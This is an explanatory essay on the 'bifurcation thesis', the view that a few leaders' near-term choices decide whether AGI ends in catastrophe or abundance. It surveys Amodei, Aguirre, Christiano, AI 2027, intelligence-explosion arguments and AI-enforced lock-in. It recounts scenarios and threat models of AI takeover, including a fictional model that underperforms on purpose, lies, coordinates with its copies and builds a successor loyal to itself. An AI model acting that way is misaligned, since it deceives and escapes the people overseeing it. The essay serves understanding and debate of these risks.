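# The bifurcation thesis: does the outcome of AGI depend on the choices of a few leaders?

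## What does the bifurcation thesis claim, and who holds it?

The bifurcation thesis is the view that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will settle humanity's long-run future, that the result will be either catastrophe or abundance, and that the decisions of a small group of people in the next few years will determine which. Heads of AI companies, AI safety researchers and campaigners against the technology all say things like this. The name is only a label for what they have in common. No school of thought goes by it, it has no founding text, and many apparent supporters accept some of its claims and reject the rest.

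AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The line between them is blurry, and writers draw it in different places. Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that there is no single "human level", because people's abilities vary widely and a machine can be far ahead of them at arithmetic while lagging at something else. He defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts and can also learn new skills. No individual human meets that standard. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes instead of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a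 task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One writer's AGI can therefore be close to another's superintelligence, which matters when comparing their forecasts.

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be the second kind, even if billions of people lived under it in reasonable comfort.

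### Four claims in one

The thesis runs together four claims, and each of them could be true while the other three are false.

The timing claim is that the years around the arrival of AGI will largely fix the long-run future. Philosophers debate a broader version, following Derek Parfit's remark that we live at the hinge of history. For AGI, the argument usually relies on lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. The timing claim could be true even if the outcome were middling, nobody had a real choice, and no small group brought it about. For example, within ten years of AGI, competition among thousands of firms and states could lead to a permanent order in which people are comfortable, a bit bored and without influence, and nothing anyone did could have changed that outcome.

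The two-outcome claim is that the possible results of AGI cluster near catastrophe and near abundance, with little between. This could be true even if there is no decisive moment and no one's choices determine the outcome. For example, whether people can keep advanced AI under control might depend on a fact of computer science that no one can alter. Humanity would then drift over three centuries into abundance if control is possible, or into catastrophe if it isn't.

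The choice claim is that the outcome depends on decisions that could really go either way. It would hold if electorates voted, generation after generation, on how much work to hand to machines, and sometimes reversed themselves. It would hold even though these decisions were spread over hundreds of millions of voters and a century or more, and led to results all along the scale from bad to good.

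The last claim, the few-people claim, is that a small number of identifiable people make the decisions that matter. This could be true even if the choice claim is false. For example, five chief executives could make every important decision about AI, each under such pressure from investors and rivals that anyone else in the job would decide the same way. If AI then turned out to have mixed and reversible effects, the timing and two-outcome claims would be false as well. Showing that a handful of people run these companies therefore doesn't establish that they hold our fate in their hands, though it is easy to infer one from the other. That inference also requires the choice claim.

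If the four claims are independent, someone who gives each a 70% chance should think the thesis is probably false, because the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. To give the thesis even odds, they would need to give each claim about an 84% chance.

The claims are not independent, though. An intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, would shorten the decisive period to months, leave the decisions to whoever ran the leading project, and make extreme results more likely. If the explosion has even odds, and each claim is 90% likely with it and 50% likely without it, each claim is still 70% likely overall. But the chance that all four are true rises to half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.5⁴, or about 36%.

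Other links between the claims make it less likely that all four are true. A close race among many companies brings the decisive years sooner, but it also leaves each company less room to stop and increases the number of people whose decisions matter. If four claims are each 70% likely, the probability that all of them are true can in principle be anywhere from zero to 70%. The 24% is a starting point, and how far to move from it depends on how the claims are related.

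### Amodei and Aguirre

Amodei published his essay on January 26, 2026. It is about 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). The essay's title comes from Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence".

He gives two reasons for the timing claim. AI systems have improved predictably for a decade as developers added computing power and training, and AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next system. In January he thought AI might be one or two years away from building its next generation by itself. He then asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027, and to consider it as a national security adviser would. The adviser would worry about what the country wants, whether terrorists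 could hire its people or a dictator could own it, what it would do to everyone else's jobs, and what the speed of change alone would break. He places the "critical period" for building such a system in the next several years. This is also why he cares so much about chips. China is several years behind the United States in making the most advanced ones, so withholding them now would cover the critical period. He allows that AI may advance more slowly than he expects.

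Amodei is not entirely consistent about the claim that there are only two outcomes. He ends his essay by saying that humanity will either build a "beautiful society" or succumb to "slavery and destruction". But earlier he describes several outcomes in between, including a world divided among autocratic blocs, an underclass whose abilities no longer earn a living wage, and people who lead pleasant lives while an AI tells them what to do at every moment.

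He asserts the choice claim within narrow limits. If people act "decisively and carefully", he thinks the odds are good. Yet he calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Should one company refuse to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and should all the democracies refuse, authoritarian states would carry on. What remains is to deny those states chips for a few years and spend the lead on building more carefully. (Company heads went on to call for a slowdown later in 2026.)

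That argument also counts against the few-people claim, at least for company heads, because one executive's refusal changes little if rivals would fill the gap. Amodei does fear that a few people could use AI to seize power. He lists AI companies like his own among the possible culprits, and worries about a drone army with too few "fingers on the button". But he treats this as a danger that law should prevent, and he says the outcome depends on humanity's character and determination as a species.

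Aguirre, a physicist whose essay the Future of Life Institute published in March 2025, thinks the main choice is whether to build powerful AI, while Amodei thinks it is coming and asks how well people will handle it. Aguirre wants governments to "close the Gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence at a superhuman level, and developers to build "Tool AI" that stays under human control.

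His reasons for expecting the worst from AGI come out most clearly in a chapter of the essay, Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* A race to AGI, he argues, can end in only four ways:

1. An agreement or an outside force stops it.
2. One party wins and stops the others.
3. The racers destroy one another's capacity to race.
4. Several parties reach superintelligence at about the same time.

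Aguirre thinks a clean win is close to impossible, because the other powers, some of them with nuclear weapons, would see a rival's approaching victory as their own end and would attack first. If several powers finish the race at the same time, either AI ends up in charge or hostile powers hold extraordinary weapons. He concludes that unless somebody halts the race, it will end in a catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner. This argument depends mostly on the claim that rivals would attack, which requires governments to notice the lead in time, believe it is decisive, and prefer war to second place. Aguirre supports the claim with reasoning about incentives, but a government could fail to do any one of these things.

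He explicitly makes the timing claim that the consequences of general-purpose AI will largely determine humanity's future and that the decision to build superhuman systems is irreversible. He holds a modified version of the two-outcome claim, in which the good future is one where nobody builds AGI. He is the most emphatic of these writers about choice. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he calls the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". In his account, governments would exercise that choice by tracking the computing power used for AI, capping it by law, holding developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and regulating the rest in tiers according to risk.

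Aguirre agrees that the outcome currently depends on a few people, but he objects to this. He says a handful of huge companies are racing under little oversight, but humanity's destiny need not lie "in the hands of a few CEOs in Silicon Valley". His own plan relies on a different concentration of power, since governments would enforce the caps through the few firms that make the specialized chips.

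### Two warnings from the autumn of 2026

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, says that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and calls for a pause in AI development now. He does not claim that the figure is precise. It reflects basic disputes about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

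Irving's 50% doesn't show that he accepts the choice claim, because a person can give 50% to extinction without knowing whether superintelligence is controllable, while thinking that no decision will affect the answer. In his separate statement about the next two to 10 years, he does assert the choice claim, along with the timing claim. The two outcomes he describes there are living and dying, which is only half of the two-outcome claim, because people could survive in many futures that fall short of abundance. "Our actions" could also be anyone's, so the few-people claim doesn't follow.

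Paul Christiano comes closer to that claim. He runs the Alignment Research Center, formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures over three evenings in Toronto, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Hinton also expressed alarm about alignment (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Christiano opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

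He has attached several numbers to the warning:

- He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- Over three years it is near 50% if AI labs fail to take proactive steps, a condition reported in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
- He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This figure comes from an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

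The two figures are consistent, because one in three is the chance that such a system exists and 10% is the chance that AI takes over.

Christiano asserts the timing claim in its strongest form, with a timeline of one to three years. He also asserts the choice claim, since the three-year figure depends on what the labs do. He argues that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the technology in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and an American lab that saw its own models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. He is addressing the people who run a few companies, so this is a version of the few-people claim, though his worry about China also involves at least one government. His argument doesn't depend on the two-outcome claim. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during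 a takeover or soon after, and he regards a takeover as terrible even if they don't.

### *AI 2027* and the six-to-four vote

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published the most vivid version of the thesis, the narrative scenario *AI 2027*, in April 2025. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it has had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance.

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI system Agent-4 does AI research better than people can. In the autumn of 2027, the safety staff find that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, which suggests that Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. Neither finding is proof, since the probes are prone to false alarms. The staff write a memo, a whistleblower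 leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The researchers tell the committee that the whole project relies on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of politicians and generals, helps run an arms build-up against China, and then agrees to a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030, the AI system that both countries adopted under the peace deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

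In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. When the copies are questioned in isolation, their lies no longer match. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with a model whose reasoning people can read. A few years later, there are cures for many diseases, fusion power and a basic income.

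In the scenario, humanity survives if two committee members change their minds, and that vote illustrates all four claims. But a scenario can show only that the claims are consistent with each other, and its authors' own comments weaken even that support. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They describe the slowdown ending's technical assumptions as optimistic and say that success also takes luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", so even in their story the right vote is far from enough. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend either path as a whole.

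The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* itself has two possible outcomes. By then the committee consists of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, and it controls the AI systems and with them the hard power. It may hand that power back to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely, and *AI 2027* treats both as plausible. A rich population under a permanent oligarchy doesn't fit neatly into the two-outcome claim. Rodriguez and Cox don't count it as a happy ending, and they summarize the whole scenario as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

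Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised the scenario. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that they moved autonomous coding by AI from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, and gave no new date for the end of humanity. Kokotajlo added that their forecasts were already later than 2027 at publication, so the year in the title was never their central estimate. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from his research group, also drops the single dominant company. It gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because the real race looked that close at the start of 2026, so one committee can no longer decide the outcome alone.

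The largest change came in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of action, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan involves a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly and disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Kokotajlo still reasons from a fork, telling Semafor that to enjoy the abundance, "you need to avoid the risks involved", but now two governments and a whole industry have to choose well.

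### Same stakes, opposite choices

People who accept the stakes still disagree about what to do, and their answers fall into two doctrines. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power, so the right side must get there first. Amodei, a cautious adherent, wants a coalition of democracies to lead in powerful AI, deny chips to the Chinese Communist Party, and use the lead partly for safety. The extinction doctrine is that nobody will control superintelligence, so it makes no difference who builds it. The research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). Andrea Miotti concludes in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now, without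 waiting for another warning shot.

These camps disagree on two questions. The first is whether the winner of a race to AGI would control what it had built. Amodei thinks careful training and inspection can probably ensure this, and he considers the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power a vague theory that people mistake for proof. If he is wrong, a democratic victory is worth nothing. The second is whether rival states can hold each other to an agreement. Amodei sees no meaningful way to enforce a halt, while Aguirre and the AI Futures Project think monitoring chips and computing power would make one enforceable. If they are wrong, a ban in one country would leave another to build AGI alone.

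A third doctrine, replacement, competes with both. It is the view that AI will take over a large share of human work without ending or remaking civilization, and anyone who believes this has no reason to accept the bifurcation thesis. But accepting the thesis doesn't determine which policy to support. For example, a member of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* could believe all four claims and still not know which way to vote.

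## Why might AGI fix the long-run future within a few years?

Most inventions, even very important ones, give people time to correct their mistakes. Electricity spread over several decades, and a city that made a bad choice about it could usually change it later. Anyone who claims that AGI might settle the long-run future within a few years needs to explain why AGI would be different.

In the usual explanation, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and decades of technical progress happen in a few years. By then the leading project may be too strong for its rivals to overrule. Whoever is in charge, whether one party or several, would then use AI to make their arrangements last.

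### A century in a decade

The fullest argument for an intelligence explosion is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. It compares human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year worldwide, with AI research effort, which was on course to grow about 25-fold a year. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers would be needed to do the same work remotely.

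The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. The number of chips AI companies used to run their models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents. At these rates, AI companies could run about 25 times as many AI workers each year as the year before. This estimate leaves out that the workers also get smarter.

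MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. They compare annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%, which makes the gap look larger than it does in doubling times. AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in nearly 18 years, a ratio closer to 80. That is still more than enough for their argument. The growth of AI effort hardly matters while AI does a tiny share of the world's research, but it matters enormously once AI does half.

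If AI research effort equaled human research effort on some date and both growth rates continued, the effort accumulated over the following two years and seven months or so would match what humans alone would put in over the hundred years from that date. If AI effort grew only fivefold a year, this would take a little under five years. The calculation assumes that human and AI effort are interchangeable and that progress depends only on effort.

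The authors expect some trends to slow. They think the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they run into limits such as electricity, probably within a decade, and that better algorithms might add another factor of 1,000. Together, that is about fivefold growth a year, compared with more than tenfold when they were writing. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up the most, and particle physics and drug development much less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. They conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

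To show why a century of progress in a decade would be dangerous, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The danger arises because people and parliaments wouldn't speed up much. If everything sped up equally, Kennedy would also think ten times faster, and the shorter deadlines wouldn't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

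In that decade, people would face what the paper calls grand challenges, developments that force consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. These include AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, a dictator who no longer needs human soldiers, a scramble for resources in space, and the question of what rights to give digital beings if they can suffer. The paper argues that people can't leave all of these to a trustworthy superintelligence, because some of the challenges will arrive before it is built and some solutions work only in advance. An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will have it.

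They wrote the paper partly to dispute the claim that there are only two outcomes, since they think the future depends on many such decisions and not only on whether AI obeys us. Their argument also doesn't show that AGI would fix the long-run future within a few years. After a hectic decade, people could spend a slower century repairing their mistakes, unless something prevented them from reversing the bad decisions.

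### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In 2025 this was mostly extrapolation. By autumn 2026 there was direct evidence, and the leading companies' reports differed.

Google was the most skeptical. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans were still involved.

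The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview and the safety report could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other and a company has reasons to sound impressive in one and calm in the other. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them alone. And if each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need increasing help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

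Anthropic's case is different because outsiders looked at it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about this technology has come from the companies themselves. Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment for its evaluations, worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October.

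METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The details in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show how uncertain the figure is:

- The main estimate is a 1.9-fold speedup (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
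- With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.
- METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The result is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR about what it contained. One reason to trust METR is that it has criticized Anthropic before. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey on model use was little evidence of the overall risk, because of its small sample and its framing, and because people answer such questions badly. The result also surprised some experts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating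 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Speeding up a lab's researchers is still some way from replacing them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could make a discovery on their own. Human researchers had recently published a training method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Epoch gave the same problem, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, to leading models that had never seen the paper on this method. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This was only one discovery and may be unrepresentative, but the result is consistent with METR's, because an assistant can make a researcher far more productive and still be poor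 at deciding what to research.

So there is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research in at least one company. An intelligence explosion also requires the speedup to feed on itself, with faster progress producing better AI, which then speeds up progress further. A single doubling can't establish that. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes experts as split on the question. Some expected a rapid acceleration that would leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others saw only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

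### Will computing power hold it back?

The main objection is that limited computing resources would hold back research even if AI made researchers faster. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI can write scripts and fix bugs in hours instead of days, but testing each idea still takes chips, electricity and clean data. Faster researchers then just form a longer queue for the same machines. In January, DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said that shortages of high-bandwidth memory were limiting how fast AI could scale, and that this might be a good thing (Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

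Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its Anthropic report or see the unredacted version, accepts that computing power matters and tries to estimate how much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she notes that AI improves through more hardware and better software, and that researchers speed up only the software. If hardware contributes 4 points of progress a year and software 6, roughly the proportions in MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, then doubling the total from 10 to 20 while hardware still contributes 4 requires software to improve about 2.7 times as fast, going from 6 points to 16. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

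Better software in turn comes from labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor under a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard formula economists use. Making software improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labor. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold.

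On Cotra's account, the bottleneck has already reduced a tenfold gain in labor to a twofold gain in progress. Extending her model slightly shows when it would also stop an explosion. If AI does nearly all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This multiplies the rate of discovery by the square root of two, a 41% increase. Progress then keeps accelerating without new chips if each doubling makes the next one less than 41% harder, and slows down if the increase in difficulty is greater than that.

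Nobody outside the labs has a reliable figure for this. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The model could also be wrong about how labor and experiments combine. In Cotra's version, enough extra labor can always make up for scarce computing power. But if a third of a project's time is spent on experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast researchers could only triple its pace. Skilled researchers can often design smaller experiments, which loosens this limit but doesn't remove it. The doubling at Anthropic is consistent with both views. If progress reached four or five times the old rate on a similar supply of chips, O'Shei's side would find that much harder to explain.

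Even a modest intelligence explosion would bring AGI sooner and leave people less time to prepare. The larger claim, that a century of progress could happen in a decade, also depends on laboratories, factories and clinical trials outside AI, and on how quickly firms and governments adopt what AI invents.

### A lead that nobody can overrule

Fast progress would matter more if it put one party in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could then create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. That body might be a government, a company or an AI.

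Bostrom argues that the likelihood of one project reaching superintelligence well ahead of the others depends on how long the transition takes compared with the gap between projects. In past races for important technologies, such as the atomic bomb and the satellite, the runner-up was typically between a few months and a few years behind. If AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days, the first project will probably complete the transition before the next one begins it. If the transition takes decades, many projects will be at a similar stage throughout. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible.

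An intelligence explosion also makes a short lead worth more. If two labs follow the same path three months apart, at ten times today's pace, the leader is ahead by what would now be two and a half years of progress. In a war, one side might have a working missile defense while the other still has only a plan for one.

But rivals could catch up by poaching staff, stealing a model, or working out from a competitor's product what is possible. Anthropic is clearly worried about this, since it described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy might preserve a lead, but if the leader sells its best models to the public, its competitors' engineers can use them too.

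Whoever has the lead may also choose not to use it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom discusses this case and thinks an AI might behave differently. In his view, human governments hesitate because they are unsure of winning, can't easily coordinate their own people, and care less about each additional gain in power. An AI with ambitious goals might have none of these inhibitions. This argument is reasonable if the AI itself is in charge, but it is weaker if a human government is, because the government would still be unsure of winning and have to answer to voters, and its generals might object.

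Nuclear weapons also make the physical side harder. A country that wanted to overrule a nuclear power would need to find its submarines and missiles or stop the missiles in flight, and if it missed one submarine, it could lose several cities. Superintelligence might invent a way around this. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial expansion to follow the explosion in research, and that expansion would supply the factories needed. But factories take time to build and are easy to see from a satellite, so rivals would have warning and, as Aguirre argues, a motive to attack.

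For these reasons, a decisive strategic advantage is the most doubtful step in the argument. But the long-run future could be fixed within a few years without one, because two or three powers of similar strength could sign an agreement that nobody can later undo. How a small group might seize power within one country is a separate question.

### Why the result might last

Both routes need lock-in. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that several developments could make the effects of other events nearly as permanent as those of extinction. These include a global concentration of power and institutions that AGI enforces, and AI makes the most difference to the second. The paper is responding to the common view that only extinction has lasting effects, and that the consequences of everything else fade as later generations change their minds.

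Human institutions are bad at staying the same. A founder dies, and the successor has other ideas. Officials reinterpret the rules, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. A regime that wanted to last would have to solve each of these problems, and AGI offers something for all of them:

1. The founders write down their rules or values, and train an AI to interpret and apply them.
2. They store exact copies of that AI in many places. Computers can detect and correct errors in stored data, so the thousandth copy can be identical to the first.
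3. They put copies in charge of the police, the army and the courts. These enforcers don't get tired, take bribes or sympathize with a crowd.
4. If one copy starts to reason differently, the others compare it with the stored original and replace it.

The same AI can still be applying the same constitution in a thousand years, even to people whose great-grandparents never agreed to it. It needs no successor, so there is no succession crisis. MacAskill also expects that the first immortal beings may appear within our lifetimes. If a ruler were one of them, death would no longer limit how long a dictatorship could last.

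Space could have a similar effect. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first party to build on a large scale in the solar system could end up with far more resources than everyone who stayed on Earth. Stars are so far apart that an attacker would need years to travel between them. If this makes settled star systems easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them, and a hasty division of property could last as long as the stars do. But nobody knows whether future technology would make defense easier than attack.

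A skeptic can point out that regimes declared permanent have collapsed before. The First Emperor of China expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it collapsed after 15 years. The Nazis' Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union broke up after 69 years, despite having nuclear weapons and an enormous secret police.

Those who think AGI could make a regime permanent reply that it would have removed the causes of collapse for some past regimes. The Qin dynasty fell apart in the succession struggles and revolts after the First Emperor died. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup meant to save the Soviet Union failed within days. Loyal machines would have stormed the building. The Third Reich fits the argument less well, because foreign armies destroyed it, and internal loyalty can't prevent that. Lock-in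 of this kind therefore needs either a world government or an agreement among all the powers that could overturn it.

Locking in the founders' values also requires an AI that will apply them faithfully, forever, in situations the founders never imagined. Researchers can't yet guarantee that a model will do this even briefly. If the AI enforcers develop their own goals, they might lock in those instead, which would still make the timing claim true. But they might also be erratic, and an order run by erratic machines could fall like any other. If the enforcers were exact copies, they would all share the same blind spots, and a rebel who found one could exploit it everywhere at once.

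The founders of an AGI-enforced treaty must also want it to be permanent. They could include an amendment procedure. Many constitutions have one because their drafters expected to get something wrong. Rivals who distrust each other might prefer to leave it out, because each would fear how the other could use it.

In a summary of his paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill writes that he is not very confident lock-in will happen. He also gives it a longer window than most believers in the bifurcation thesis do. He thinks the mechanisms are fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes, whereas Christiano and Irving talk about the next few years. If AGI arrived in 2028 and nobody could enforce a permanent order until 2060, people would have three decades to change course, although they might have to do so with an AI police force already in place.

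## Could the outcome be settled gradually, with no decisive moment?

The arguments that the outcome will be settled quickly and permanently assume that what happens inside a few AI labs soon changes everything outside them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control throughout. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors think people could lose control permanently but gradually, without a coup or a takeover. On either account, no single person or group decides the outcome.

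### Electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. The word "normal" has misled some readers. The authors compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy. What they consider normal is the route by which AI comes to affect people, which has three stages:

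1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Diffusion is the long process in which people and firms take up the products and rearrange their work around them. Sometimes the law has to change too.

Faster invention doesn't necessarily mean faster diffusion, because each stage has its own speed limits. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI had a similar start. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but it was used for at most 3.5% of working hours.

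One obstacle is what the essay calls the capability-reliability gap. An AI system may do a task impressively in a demonstration and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. A sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic also proved unreliable. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

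Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organizations to keep control. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and people have always gained it by using tools. They don't expect AI alone to be much more capable than people working with AI. If so, controlling AI is mostly an engineering and management problem. Companies can audit systems before using them, monitor them in use, install automatic cut-offs, and give each program access only to what it needs. More and more jobs would consist of this supervision. The market would help, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They again cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

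Narayanan and Kapoor think no single moment decides the outcome, because AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, and deployment consists of thousands of separate decisions, many of them reversible. The day after a lab announced AGI, most insurers would still be assessing risks with statistical methods from decades ago, as they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor also think no particular date marks the automation of the whole economy, because when AI makes a task cheap, people shift to tasks that AI can't yet do.

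But *AI as Normal Technology* leaves two gaps that matter for the timing claim. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025 and says of what comes after, "We do not know," so a decisive period could still come later. The essay also excludes military AI, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. The argument for lock-in relies heavily on automated soldiers and police, so the essay doesn't answer that argument.

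### Fast labs in a slow economy

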